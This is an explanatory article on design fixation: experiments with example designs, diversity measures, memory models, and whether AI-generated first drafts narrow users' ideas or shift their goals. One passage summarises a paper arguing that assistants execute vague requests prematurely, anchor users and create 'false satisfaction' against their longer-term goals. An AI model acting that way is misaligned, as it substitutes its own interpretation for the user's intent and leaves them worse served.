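# Do AI-generated first drafts cause design fixation and narrow what users aim for?

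## Design fixation and the question about AI drafts

Design fixation is the tendency of people who are designing something to stay close to solutions they already know or have just seen, often without noticing, which limits the ideas they explore. Psychologists and design researchers have studied it since the early 1990s, mostly by showing people an example solution and then looking for its features in what they draw next. When a user asks a generative AI assistant such as ChatGPT for help with an essay, a logo or a web page, it often returns a complete or near-complete first draft before the user has worked out what they want. The user's later ideas may stay close to this draft, as they would to an example solution. The draft may also set the purpose of the work without anyone having chosen it.

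The term "design fixation" comes from Jansson and Smith, who in 1991 described a "blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits what designers come up with at the conceptual stage, when the broad shape of a solution is still open. They found that student designers who saw a picture of an existing product tended to repeat its features, including its faults. Some later definitions count a restriction as fixation only if the result is bad, but the working definition in Crilly and Cardoso (2017), *Where next for research on fixation, inspiration and creativity in design?*, does not. That definition, which came out of a workshop of specialists, covers any restricted search of the possible designs that results from an unconscious bias, whether from experience, knowledge or assumptions. Whether the restriction does harm depends on who is judging. In aerospace, for example, sticking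 to an old part may be beneficial because a changed part may need new tests and a new certificate.

### Three forms of fixation

Youmans and Arciszewski (2014), in *Design fixation*, thought the term "design fixation" covered so many things that it was hurting research. They proposed three categories: unconscious adherence, conscious blocking and intentional resistance.

In unconscious adherence, earlier designs influence a designer without her noticing. *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (Howard, Maier and colleagues, 2013), which works from an earlier version of the scheme, describes a designer who proposes an idea as new after having encountered it before. In conscious blocking, the designer knows that she is unable to break free of a concept. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues,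 2024) describes this category a little differently, as a designer seeing other paths but dismissing them, perhaps only for the moment, out of commitment to the current direction. In intentional resistance, the designer decides to keep the old design because she prefers it, as when a company keeps its research inside the field it already knows.

Howard and colleagues point out that example solutions fit this scheme badly, because a designer may know she is reusing part of an example without seeing how far it has fixed her thinking. They therefore classify fixation by whether the designer is aware of the influence and whether she encountered its source before or during the task. This adds a fourth type, unconscious blocking, in which she encounters the source during the task but does not notice its influence. An AI draft arrives during the task, so its unnoticed effects would belong to this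 type. The term has not become standard, and Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, who study AI-generated images, use "unconscious adherence" instead.

### A poster for the community garden

Suppose a volunteer types "a poster for our community garden" into an AI assistant. Within seconds, it produces a finished poster for an open day, with a photograph of sunflowers across the top half, the date in large green letters, three columns of attractions and a map in the corner. She never mentioned an open day, but the garden holds one every June, so the draft looks sensible, and she starts correcting the date and street and choosing a warmer green.

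The garden lacks people to water in August and turn the compost in January. The committee has been complaining for months that nobody signs up.

The draft can now cause two different problems, fixation on a solution and goal narrowing. If the volunteer later sketches some posters of her own and they all have a photograph on top and three columns below, she has fixated on a solution. She may not notice the resemblance (unconscious adherence), she may be sick of the sunflowers but unable to picture anything else (conscious blocking), or she may refuse to start again because the draft is good enough (intentional resistance). If she instead forgets about the year-round helpers, the problem is goal narrowing, in which the interpretation of the task in the draft displaces other aims the person might have pursued. The loss shows up in the requirements, each of which is a single checkable condition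 that the finished work should meet. One requirement of the poster the garden needed was "A passer-by can see how to sign up for a weekly shift", and nothing in the draft would remind her of it.

Crilly and Cardoso had already distinguished fixation on a problem, a goal, a process and a solution, and observed that nearly all the experiments concern early idea generation. Writers on AI have since named other problems. *MAIA* (2026), a paper on software that helps people commission art, uses "Premature Example Fixation" for the risk that an early AI-generated image replaces what the client had in mind. In *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue that assistants often treat a vague request as a full specification and finish the job while the user's intentions are still abstract. They list three failures that may overlap. Premature execution means carrying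 out a request before the user has formed an intent, anchoring means that early output constrains later thinking, and false satisfaction means that an exchange feels successful but works against the user's longer-term goals. This is a position paper, and it leaves open how often these failures occur.

### Four claims

The worry about AI drafts contains four claims, which discussions of the subject easily run together:

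1. People copy the draft.
2. The range of ideas shrinks.
3. The goal changes.
4. The person would not endorse the new goal on reflection.

The last claim uses "reflective endorsement" to mean accepting a goal after considering the alternatives with adequate information and time. The claims may sometimes describe stages of a single process, but each can be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

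Copying from a draft does not necessarily narrow the range of designs. The volunteer could deliberately put the draft's map and date line on ten otherwise different posters because visitors need both. Howard and colleagues object to treating resemblance to an example as fixation for this reason, since a creative solution may borrow something useful. Jansson and Smith avoided this problem by planting faults in their examples. *Creativity and fixation in the real world* (Crilly, 2019) explains that these faults contradicted the brief, so a designer who repeated them presumably did not mean to. An ordinary AI draft has no planted faults, and much of it is worth keeping, so copying from it is weaker evidence of fixation than copying a deliberately flawed design, such as a leaky cup.

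A smaller range of designs doesn't imply that the goal has changed. If someone who wants year-round helpers makes ten nearly identical posters asking for them, they have explored very little but kept their goal. It is just as possible, and easier to miss, that they make ten very different posters but all of them advertise the open day instead.

Bhat, Shah and colleagues (2026) found something close to this second pattern in *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*. They asked 14 people to redesign the Google or Apple health app with Figma Make, a tool that turns written instructions into working screens. The participants' designs for combining their health data varied a good deal. None of them asked the tool for a privacy feature, although privacy ranked third of six design values in a survey at the end, with 53 of a possible 84 points. This resembles the case of the forgotten helpers,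 but it is weak evidence that AI caused the omission. Bhat and colleagues suggest that privacy sits in settings and permissions, which a screen design does not show. They also had no comparison group working without AI, and people sketching by hand might have left privacy out too. Since privacy still ranked high at the end of the session, the participants had not stopped caring about it. They left it out of their designs, which is a milder problem than a change in their goals.

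Finally, a changed goal may be a better one. One of the same participants rejected a progress bar for tracking the menstrual cycle, and the tool offered four other directions. The resulting design included a display of the cycle's phases, which the participant "wouldn't have actually thought of" and was glad to have. *The Boundaries of Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper, allows that generated work may reveal or refine an aim the person already had, or help create one. If the volunteer saw a recruiting poster next to the open-day one, she might say that the open day is the better idea because visitors will sign up on the spot, or she might regret the change. We can't tell which from the fact that she kept the draft. For much the same reason, Bhat and colleagues warn researchers against treating AI-assisted designs as straightforward evidence of what people prefer.

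### Measuring copying and range

Researchers have formulas for measuring copying and the range of ideas. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues used four of the common ones in an experiment where 60 people with some experience of visual design sketched chatbot avatars after seeing an example avatar with 14 marked features.

The fixation score is the share of the example's marked features that reappear in a person's own design:

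fixation score = features repeated from the example ÷ marked features in the example

A sketch that repeats 4 of the 14 features scores 4/14, or 0.29. Two raters who did not know the purpose of the experiment counted the repeated features. The score covers only the example whose features someone has marked, so it can miss copying from AI images. A designer may fixate on the AI's images instead of the original example, which Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues call fixation displacement. Her score would then fall even though she copied just as much.

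The number of ideas, which this literature calls fluency, is a plain count of the sketches a person finishes in the time allowed. It carries no information about how different they are. For that, the raters sorted all 277 sketches into clusters of similar designs, 83 in the end, and gave each person a variety score:

variety = (clusters the person's ideas fall into − 1) ÷ (all clusters − 1)

Someone whose sketches all fall into one cluster scores 0, and someone with sketches in five clusters scores 4/82, or about 0.05. The second score looks low only because nobody could fill 83 clusters in twenty minutes. People who draw more also tend to reach more clusters, so a tool that only slows people down will also lower their variety.

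Originality concerns how rare an idea is among other people:

originality = 1 − (other people with an idea in the same cluster ÷ all other people)

In a group of 60, an idea that six others also had scores 1 − 6/59, or 0.90. The originality score depends on what the rest of the group drew, so the same sketch of a smiling robot scores lower when more people have drawn one.

Clusters need human raters. A measure that a computer can apply to thousands of written ideas is semantic diversity, and it starts from embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with related meanings tend to get lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings u and v measures how nearly the directions agree:

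cos(u, v) = (u · v) ÷ (|u| |v|)

The upper term multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results; the lower one divides out their lengths. Identical directions give 1, and directions at right angles give 0. For a set of ideas,

semantic diversity = 1 − the average cosine similarity over all pairs of ideas

*Scanvas* (2026), a study of a tool for developing design ideas, measures the diversity of a set of ideas as one minus their average pairwise similarity. If three poster ideas have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 0.7 and the diversity is 0.3. *Scanvas* notes that averaging over pairs has the advantage that the number of ideas does not directly determine the score.

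Similarity scores also depend on wording, however. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives two human ideas that both amount to eating more fruit but have a similarity of only 0.37. Two ideas from a language model, for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, score 0.71, largely because both descriptions mention sensors, tracking and a companion app. Comparing these scores can therefore exaggerate how much narrower AI ideas are than human ones. The same presumably applies when people keep their own ideas and let an assistant polish the prose.

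Whichever measure a study uses, its results depend a good deal on whose ideas it compares. Within-person diversity is how much one person's ideas differ from each other, and across-person diversity is how much the ideas of many people differ from each other. If ten volunteers each sketch one open-day poster, one recruiting poster and one poster for a harvest sale, every volunteer has a varied set, but the other nine sets add nothing new to the first. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) compared people using ChatGPT with people using a deck of creativity cards. Each person's ideas were about as varied in both groups, but ideas from different ChatGPT users were more alike than ideas from different card users. This lower across-person diversity is called homogenization, and a person working alone with an assistant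 cannot see it.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, put across-person diversity in a general form:

diversity = the expected value of 1 − k(a, b)

Here a and b are two works drawn at random from the whole collection, and k is any measure of their similarity. If k is 1 for two works of the same category and 0 otherwise, the result is the Gini–Simpson index, the chance that a and b belong to different categories. With eight open-day posters and two recruiting posters, the index is 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²), or 0.32.

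The general form also shows what to expect when only some people use the AI. If a share x of them do, then

diversity(x) = (1 − x)² H + x² A + 2x(1 − x) M

where H is the diversity among unaided works, A the diversity among AI-assisted works, and M the average dissimilarity between a work of one kind and a work of the other. Put in some invented numbers, H = 0.6, A = 0.4 and M = 0.7. With half the people using the AI, diversity is still 0.6, exactly where it began, because the assisted works differ so much from the rest. With everyone using it, diversity is 0.4. A study of partial adoption could thus miss a loss that arrives later.

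Sorting the works by purpose, as with the eight open-day posters, lets a diversity measure detect when many people converge on one goal. It cannot show that any one volunteer gave up an aim, because that requires a record of what she wanted before she saw the draft. Comparing finished posters also cannot show whether she would take that aim back.

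## Experiments with example designs before generative AI

Most experiments on design fixation follow a pattern that Jansson and Smith set in 1991. They gave senior mechanical engineering students a short brief and asked for as many designs as possible. Some students also received a drawing of one solution. Condoor and LaVoie (2007), in *Design Fixation: A Cognitive Model*, explain that the pretext for the drawing was to show the format of an answer. Jansson and Smith then compared how often the drawing's features appeared in the designs of students who had and had not seen it.

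The problems were a bicycle rack for a car, a measuring cup for blind cooks and a disposable spill-proof coffee cup. For the rack, Jansson and Smith counted designs that sat on top of the car, used suction cups or had railings for the tyres. For the coffee cup, they counted designs that would leak and designs with a straw or a mouthpiece. The copying persisted even when they told students to avoid particular features of the drawing. The groups produced nearly the same number of designs, so counting designs alone would not have revealed the effect.

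The samples were small. According to an online outline of the paper, the measuring-cup groups had 15 students without the drawing and 16 with it, and a final experiment had 13 volunteers from the structural design department of a company in Fort Worth, Texas. Jansson and Smith concluded that these professional engineers fixated too, though 13 people are too few to show whether experience makes a difference.

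*Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993) reports that the example measuring cup had no device to deal with overflow, and people who had seen it tended to leave one out as well. (Smith was an author of both papers.) This result is especially relevant to AI drafts, since the open-day poster could similarly make the garden volunteer forget the sign-up details. The people designing cups missed a requirement but didn't adopt a new goal, since the brief told everyone what the cup was for. The other experiments in this tradition also set the task in advance, so they can show copying and a smaller range of ideas, but not that people gave up one goal for another.

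### Invented toys and animals

A student who copies a bad lid from a drawing may be unable to think of a better one, or may suspect that the experimenter wants something like the drawing. Smith and colleagues designed three experiments to address these two explanations.

In the first, 94 psychology students spent 20 minutes inventing toys and 20 minutes inventing animals for an uninhabited planet just like Earth. Neither task involved solving a practical problem. Before each task, about half the students looked at three examples for 90 seconds and did not see them again. The three animals all had four legs, two antennae and a tail. The three toys all used a ball and electronics and involved a lot of physical activity.

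Students in both groups drew about three animals each. On average, the share of a student's animals that had a tail was 15% without examples and 37% with them. The share with antennae rose from 5% to 17%, and the share with four legs rose from 14% to 19%, though the difference for legs could easily be chance. Averaged over the three features, the share was 11% without examples and 24% with them. For toys, it was 22% and 35%. These gaps are roughly 0.7 and 0.6 of a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions.

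The examples made their features more common, but most of the animals that students drew after seeing three tails still had no tail. The 15% in the other group shows that a drawing can share a feature with an example the student never saw. Researchers therefore need a comparison group before they can interpret a fixation score as copying.

The second experiment, with 91 students, put 23 minutes between some of the examples and the task they belonged to. The average for animals was 42% straight after the examples and 26% after the delay. Smith and colleagues attributed the drop to the order of the tasks rather than to forgetting, because students without examples also drew fewer such features when animals came second (10%, against 19% when they came first). Some fading remains possible, since those two comparison groups had only 14 and 11 people. In *How Examples May (and May Not) Constrain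 Creativity*, Marsh, Landau and Hicks (1996) found the basic effect again in all three of their experiments.

### Telling people not to copy

The third experiment tested whether students copied the examples because they thought they should. Smith and colleagues divided 80 students into four equal groups. One group saw no examples, and a second saw them without comment. A third heard that such examples restrict creativity and that their own ideas should be as different from them as possible. The fourth heard that the examples were some of the best ideas so far and that similar ones would be preferable.

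| Group | Tail | Four legs | Antennae | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 16% | 13% | 20% | 16% |
| Examples only | 34% | 20% | 21% | 25% |
| Examples, "be different" | 53% | 22% | 23% | 33% |
| Examples, "make ideas like these" | 62% | 39% | 31% | 44% |

Asking students for ideas similar to the examples sharply increased copying, and asking for different ideas did not reduce it. Students asked to be different drew more tails on average than those given no instruction, although the difference may be due to chance. These results count against the explanation that students were already copying to please the experimenter, since a request for similar ideas would then have changed little and a request for different ones would have removed the effect. Smith and colleagues concluded that the copying was unintentional and came from memory of the examples.

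That result is good evidence that the students weren't copying the example to please the experimenters, but weaker evidence that people cannot avoid an example if they try. Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly point out in *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies* that the instruction asked for different ideas without forbidding any feature. A student could give her animal wheels and a transparent skull, keep the example's tail, and reasonably think she had followed the instruction.

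Later experiments had mixed results on whether stricter or more specific instructions reduce copying. Chrysikou and Weisberg, in *Following the wrong footsteps* (2005), asked people to think aloud while designing. People consulted the brief but still tended to follow examples with inappropriate elements, though "defixating" instructions reduced the effect. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret those results to mean that people had to be told to avoid the flaws as well as shown them. In a 2010 experiment, Yilmaz and colleagues also reduced copying by telling people not to repeat the examples. But Jansson and Smith had already forbidden particular features without success, and in 2007 Perttula and Sipilä also found copying despite an instruction against it.

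Vasconcelos and colleagues ran a larger test with 303 participants. In the first part, 168 first-year engineering students at Cambridge looked for ways to keep a growing child from needing a series of bicycles. One group of 28 saw no example. Five other groups of 28 saw a bicycle with swappable parts and received instructions ranging from strictly forbidding the use of its features to strictly requiring it. Across the whole experiment, participants who were encouraged to use an example's features copied a good deal, especially concrete parts rather than the general concept. The discouraged groups copied no less than the group without instructions.

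This result resembles the one from 1993, but the discouraged groups also resembled the group that had seen no example. There may have been little copying for the warnings to prevent, which would make the experiment better evidence that encouragement has an effect than that warnings don't.

Explaining fixation to designers may work better than a prohibition alone. Howard and colleagues gave three of Jansson and Smith's problems to 12 teams of master's students and taught some teams about fixation. Those teams reused significantly fewer elements of the examples (p = 0.025). The result is encouraging, but 12 teams are too few to settle the question. Across these studies, telling designers to be original did not reliably prevent fixation, but the results don't show that every warning is useless.

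### Disciplines and experience

Purcell, Williams and Gero (1993) report in *Fixation Effects* that early attempts to reproduce the original effect largely failed, and that what looked like fixation was sometimes closely related to familiarity with existing products. They then chose a problem from the 1991 set that let them control for familiarity, recruited designers from several disciplines and added a second example. Designers fixated only if they had the same background as the original participants and saw the original drawing rather than the new example.

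Purcell and colleagues suggested that an example has more influence when it uses principles from the designer's own training. A mechanical engineer recognizes a mechanism as a sensible starting point, while someone from another field may see only an odd gadget. This would explain why the same drawing affected one group and not another, and why the new drawing had no effect.

A second explanation is designers' education. Purcell and Gero, in *Design and other types of fixation* (1996), reviewed a series of experiments in which mechanical engineering students fixated and industrial design students did not. They linked the difference to the training of industrial designers, who learn to produce as many novel ideas as possible. But Cardoso and Badke-Schaub, in *Idea Fixation in Design* (2009), did find fixation among industrial design students. They asked 24 students to design a device to fetch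 a book from a high shelf. Eight saw a picture of a hand-held grabber, eight read a description of it and eight saw neither.

People in the picture group averaged 4.7 ideas each for extending the user's arm, against 2.0 in each of the other groups. The picture group also drew 15 devices that clamped the book horizontally, a poor method on a tightly packed shelf, while the other groups drew 5 each. These counts overstate the effect because the picture group had more ideas overall. Arm extensions made up about 41% of its ideas and about 29% of the control group's. Some students in the text group said they had deliberately skipped the description, which may explain why the text had less effect than the picture. The study is too small to overturn the earlier results, but it makes it doubtful that design training fully protects people from fixation.

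Expertise in design does not prevent fixation. Linsey, Tseng and colleagues (2010), in *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design Faculty*, ran an experiment at a 2008 workshop for people who study and teach engineering design. The 31 participants in the analysis had 45 minutes to design a peanut sheller that worked without electricity, for use in places such as Haiti and West Africa. Nine worked from the brief alone. Twelve also saw an example design, a petrol-driven press that was expensive, hard to control and unable to separate the nuts from the crushed shells. Ten saw the press along with material meant to counter its influence, including a description of the functions needed, some analogies, a list of energy sources and a rough calculation.

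The people who saw only the press had fewer ideas than the control group, reused a larger share of the press's features and proposed petrol engines more often. They knew the example had influenced them, but tended to think the influence was good. The people with the extra material reused fewer features than the group that saw only the press, but the groups were small and the difference was only suggestive (p = 0.08). They received several aids together, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

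Linsey and colleagues had expected design researchers to judge their own fixation better than most people would. The design researchers did notice that the example designs influenced them, but they misjudged the direction of that influence. Users who are satisfied with an AI draft may likewise misjudge how it affected their ideas.

### Fewer ideas, or fewer new ones

The second of the four claims is that the range of ideas shrinks. The broadest source on this is *Fixation or inspiration?* (2015), a meta-analysis by Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan that combines the results of many experiments. In *Computer-based 'mental set' tasks*, Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly summarize the literature as usually finding that people produce fewer and less varied solutions after seeing an example. Individual experiments differ on the number of ideas. Smith and colleagues found no drop, Linsey and colleagues found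 one, and the industrial design students who saw the grabber had, if anything, more ideas.

Some of the drop in the number of ideas may come from the time it takes to draw them. An example is usually a careful sketch with labels, and people who see it may take it as the standard for their own work. People without one can just write a few words, such as "adjustable frame". Vasconcelos, Neroni and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Idea representation and elaboration in design inspiration and fixation experiments* by reanalysing data from three earlier experiments. In two of them, people without an example had more ideas and wrote more of them down in words only, while people with an example worked theirs out in greater detail. So a lower count alone is poor evidence of a narrower imagination, unless the researcher controls how much detail people put into each idea.

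Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, raise a different objection, which they call the sampling probability effect. Some ideas come easily to almost everyone. If an example contains one of them, people who see the example can no longer offer that idea as new, while everyone else still can. Suppose two volunteers would each think of an open-day poster, a recruiting poster and a harvest-sale poster, and one of them is first shown an open-day poster. Both draw the same three posters, but a researcher who doesn't count ideas that a volunteer has seen in an example will give two points to the one who saw it and three to the other, even though the example didn't change what she thought of.

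Perttula and Liikkanen asked 16 mechanical engineering students to invent automatic watering devices for house plants and to think aloud as they worked. Eight of them had four quite different examples. These students averaged 9.4 ideas, against 8.8 for the others, and their ideas covered almost as many categories of solution (12.9 and 13.0). They used the categories found in the examples no more often than the others did. The only significant difference came after removing the categories the examples covered, which left 6.0 categories for students with examples and 13.0 for students without.

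The second figure did not fall, although students without examples also drew the separate tanks, timers and pumps that appeared in the examples. Perttula and Liikkanen must therefore have subtracted these categories only for the students who had seen them. That fits their argument, since a pump is a new contribution only from a student who hasn't just seen one. It also means that most of the gap came from the way they counted. By the ordinary count of categories, the examples had not narrowed the students' ideas.

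The objection is strong against any study that counts only new ideas, and it can apply to AI experiments too. It is much weaker against the evidence of copying. If an example only used up an easy idea, people who saw it should produce that idea about as often as anyone else, or less often. Smith and colleagues found more than twice as many tails among people who had seen the examples. Perttula and Liikkanen found no such rise, but they had only eight students in each group, used four dissimilar examples and told students not to replicate them. They list the number of examples and the instruction among the possible reasons for the different result.

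Their argument that people sometimes copy on purpose is more persuasive. Someone who has invented a new way to regulate the water still needs a tank, and it makes sense to take the one in the example. Their students often said aloud that they were building on an earlier idea, and did so about equally often with and without examples. The examples could also help: 13 of 47 additional solutions came just after a student had referred to an example. Sensible, deliberate copying doesn't explain why people reproduced planted flaws, such as leaky cups and petrol-driven presses, but it could explain why they reproduced features that work.

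### Common and uncommon examples

In an earlier experiment, Perttula found that people copied most when the examples contained statistically common ideas. Linsey and colleagues chose their press partly because earlier participants had often come up with similar machines.

A common example can hinder a designer in two ways. It uses up an idea she would probably have had anyway, and it pulls her next ideas towards familiar ones. An uncommon example doesn't use up an idea she would easily have had, and it may suggest a direction she would have missed. Howard and colleagues report a finding by Agogué and colleagues that an unconventional example made ideas more original than no example did. So working from a blank page isn't always best.

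Several common examples use up several easy ideas at once, but their other effects depend on how similar they are. The three animals in the 1993 experiment all had tails, so a student who forgot one animal could still be reminded of a tail by the other two. The four watering devices had no such shared feature, and Perttula and Liikkanen argue that seeing two or more dissimilar solutions should make it easy to escape a single view of the problem. The two experiments differed in too many other ways for a comparison to settle this, but they suggest that showing three similar versions of the open-day poster instead of one would do little to reduce fixation.

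People in the comparison group may fixate too. Colleen Seifert, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, has suggested that people without an example may get stuck on their own first idea. The Institute for Social Research's *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas from others* describes an experiment on this with about 120 students, half of whom began from their own design for a coffee cup or bicycle rack. If people fixate on their own ideas as readily as on other people's, the standard comparison understates how common fixation is. AI drafts would also be a less distinctive cause of fixation, because users without one often start from their own first idea.

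### Short tasks and real projects

Nearly all these experiments last an hour or less and stop at rough sketches. Including professional engineers and design faculty partly addresses the objection that the subjects are students, but not the objection that the sessions are short. In a real project, people test their ideas, are overruled by colleagues and return to the work after a few days away, any of which might weaken an example's influence.

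Neroni and colleagues came a little closer to real design work with a computer game in which 36 people with engineering qualifications designed bridges to a budget. In some rounds a bridge would stand only if it used every available anchor point, while in others it could use fewer and cost less. Participants who had become set in one approach failed to find the cheaper bridges in rounds where both approaches worked. The game measured cost and strength directly, so no judge had to decide whether an idea was novel or merely odd. The results also show that fixation can affect detailed design and can grow out of a person's own earlier success. But the task was still a short game with a solution that the researchers knew in advance.

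Crilly interviewed designers at innovation consultancies about their experience of fixation and what they do about it. They used various formal methods to encourage creative thinking, but the most effective guard was to reflect on earlier episodes of fixation, according to Cambridge Network's *Thinking inside the box*. The interviews show that professionals recognize the problem, but they don't show how often it occurs. Designers can only report the episodes they noticed, and the design faculty at the 2008 workshop misjudged their own fixation within the hour.

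Crilly's review of case studies challenges the laboratory work more sharply. It found that successful designers often develop one or a few concepts at length without surveying many alternatives. They build models, test them and keep having new ideas while they work out the details. Some of them would appear fixated in a 20-minute experiment. A narrower set of early sketches doesn't establish that the finished product will be worse, and no reply in this literature removes that objection.

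The cases also show that an old assumption can persist for a long time in real projects. When the industrial designer Kenneth Grange worked on a British train, he asked whether it needed buffers, the sprung pads that let a locomotive push loose carriages around a yard. The train didn't need them because its carriages would stay permanently coupled, and removing them improved the aerodynamics. The chief engineer acknowledged that his side had overlooked this because it had always built locomotives and carriages separately. Crilly warns that many such stories are anecdotes with little supporting data, although the account of Grange's train comes from a research interview. It is only one case, but it makes it harder to dismiss fixation as a product of students working to short deadlines.

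## Why an early example narrows the search for ideas

Psychologists have several explanations for why people stay close to an example. It may block other ideas in memory, hold their attention, serve as a starting point they change too little, look like a hint about what somebody wants, or become work they are reluctant to throw away. More than one of these can happen at once. All the explanations predict copying, but they make different predictions about when the effect should wear off and whether a second example would help. These differences matter for AI because a user can get another draft in seconds.

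### Blocked memories

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, describe a 1968 finding that people recall fewer American states if they first see some of the names as examples. Psychologists call this effect part-list cueing, because seeing part of a list as a reminder makes the rest harder to recall.

The timing of reminders matters. Wallner and Bäuml (2021), in *Self-paced part-list cuing*, had 144 students study 24 unrelated nouns and then gave them two minutes to recall 12 target nouns from their first letters. Students who began by reading the other 12 nouns as reminders recalled 37% of the targets, compared with 49% for students who saw none. A third group, who could see the reminders whenever they liked, waited 50 seconds on average and recalled 47%, about as much as the group without reminders. By that point most people have little left to recall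 unaided, since students in a follow-up test reached 43% after one minute and only 49% after two. A second experiment of the same size showed the same pattern.

*The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (Lehmer and Bäuml, 2018) reviews three main accounts of the loss. In the blocking account, reading the reminders strengthens them, so they keep coming to mind in place of the other words. In the inhibition account, recalling the reminders suppresses the memories that compete with them. In the strategy disruption account, people plan an order for recalling the list, and the reminders disrupt it. If strategy disruption is the cause, the loss should end as soon as the reminders are gone, whereas loss from blocking or inhibition should last longer. Both patterns occur. The loss tends to persist when people have studied the words once without linking them to each other, and to disappear when they have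 linked them well.

By analogy, if the garden volunteer has a worked-out plan for recruiting helpers, she should be able to recall it once she closes the AI's open-day poster. If she has only some loose thoughts about August watering, she may be unable to recall them for a while. But Lehmer and Bäuml describe experiments in which reminders improved recall after a 48-hour delay, apparently by bringing back the context in which people had learned the words. A draft might likewise help someone who last thought about the garden in the spring remember her ideas.

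All of this evidence concerns lists with a fixed set of right answers, which a task like designing a poster doesn't have. Some evidence also comes from problem solving. *Preventing fixation* describes an experiment in which people memorized neutral and misleading words. Before trying to solve word puzzles, half of them practised recalling only the neutral words, which tends to make people forget the rest. The misleading words hindered this half less than the others. The blocking account predicts this result, because a forgotten example can't block other answers.

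### SIAM and other people's ideas

The best-known model of how people come up with ideas is SIAM ("search for ideas in associative memory"). Nijstad and Stroebe presented it in *How the group affects the mind* (2006) to explain findings about brainstorming groups. It describes a two-stage search that people repeat many times.

The first stage is knowledge activation. The task and whatever the person has just seen or thought of act as a cue, which retrieves an "image" from long-term memory. *A Cognitive Ideation Support Framework using IBM Watson Services* (2024) describes an image as a central concept with its relations to other concepts. Images more strongly associated with the cue are more likely to be retrieved. In the second stage, idea production, the person forms new associations within the image or applies it to the problem. The cue "garden poster" might retrieve a summer fair, which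 gives the volunteer a plant stall, a children's trail and a cake table. Eventually, an attempt produces no new idea. Nijstad and Stroebe call this a cognitive failure, and argue that such failures strongly affect how long people persist and how much they enjoy the work.

An example can help or hurt the search for ideas because it changes the cue. *Formulating or Fixating* (2024) explains that an example raises the activation of related concepts, which makes some ideas more likely and others less likely. Examples that differ in meaning should lead to diverse ideas, and *Theoretical exploration of task features that facilitate student sensemaking in physics* (2023) applies this prediction to physics questions. Several similar examples should keep people in one area, though they may still find plenty of ideas there.

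Kohn and Smith tested something close to this in 2011, in three experiments described in *Stuck on your ideas* (Fradera, 2011). Undergraduates spent 20 minutes at a computer listing ways to improve Texas A&M University. In the first experiment, students who could read three other people's ideas in a chat window covered fewer categories between them than the same number of students working alone. In the second, each student had one chat partner, who secretly worked for the experimenters and sent between one and twenty typical ideas from common categories such as food and transport. Students who received many of these ideas listed about as many of their own in total, but their ideas were less novel and covered fewer categories. They listed more ideas within the categories they were shown, as SIAM predicts.

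In the third experiment, some students saw typical ideas during the first half only. Those who then took a five-minute break to do an unrelated task produced 86% more ideas in the second half, and covered 57% more categories, than those who worked straight through. The break made no difference to students who had not seen the ideas.

The review *Creativity* lists several theories of why breaks help: unconscious work on the problem, rest, useful cues from the surroundings, and the fading of inappropriate old ideas. The first three should help everyone, so a benefit only for students who had seen the typical ideas supports the fading explanation. The percentages warrant some caution because Kohn's dissertation on the same experiments, *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, calls the findings on breaks "mixed".

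### A small model of copying and coverage

Kohn and Smith's students narrowed their search without having fewer ideas. The opposite combination is also possible, in which people copy a lot but hardly narrow their search at all. A simple model shows how. It borrows a rule from SAM, an older memory model, which *On testing the strength independence assumption in retrieval-induced forgetting* describes: the chance that a memory comes up depends on its strength relative to the others. Applied to families of similar solutions, the rule is

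chance of a family = strength of that family ÷ total strength of all families

Suppose a problem has ten equally strong families and a person has six ideas, each drawn independently. She misses any given family with a probability of 0.9⁶, or 0.53, so on average

coverage = 10 × (1 − 0.9⁶) = 4.7 families

Now an example makes one family five times as strong as each of the others. The total strength is 5 + 9 = 14, so 5/14 of her ideas, or 36%, fall in the example's family. Coverage becomes

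coverage = [1 − (9/14)⁶] + 9 × [1 − (13/14)⁶] = 0.93 + 3.23 = 4.2 families

The share of ideas that resemble the example has risen from 10% to 36%, while coverage has dropped by only 11%, so a small experiment could easily detect the copying but miss the narrowing. Coverage has dropped so little partly because she is now almost certain to include the example's family, which makes up for nearly half of the coverage she loses in other families.

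Having more ideas can also make up for the loss. With eight ideas instead of six, the person with the example covers 5.0 families, more than she would have covered with six ideas and no example. Oppenheimer and Patterson (2025), in *Thinking outside the box means thinking outside the search engine*, found a similar pattern among real students, who had three minutes to list uses for an umbrella. Students who could search Google, which readily offered a list of ten, came up with 9.7 uses on average, against 7.8 for the others. But when Oppenheimer and Patterson pooled the answers of nine or more students, the groups without Google had more distinct uses, because Google had made the students' lists overlap.

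Real families of ideas are not equally strong, and this changes the results considerably. In *How minimal executive feedback influences creative idea generation*, Ezzat, Camarda and colleagues (2017) used the problem of dropping a hen's egg from ten metres without breaking it. Solutions collected over five years fall into ten families, but 81% of the solutions belong to three (cushioning the landing, protecting the egg and slowing the fall). The remaining 19% are spread over seven families, which include training an eagle to carry the egg down.

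If those three families share the 81% equally and the other seven share the rest, six ideas cover an average of 3.6 families with no example. That is fewer than the 4.2 in the first model with an example, so people's ordinary habits may narrow a search more than an example does. An example that gives one of the common families five times its original weight lowers coverage to 2.7. If the example favors a rare family by the same amount, coverage rises to 3.8 because it draws ideas away from the common families. This fits the earlier finding that people can produce more original ideas with an unconventional example than with none.

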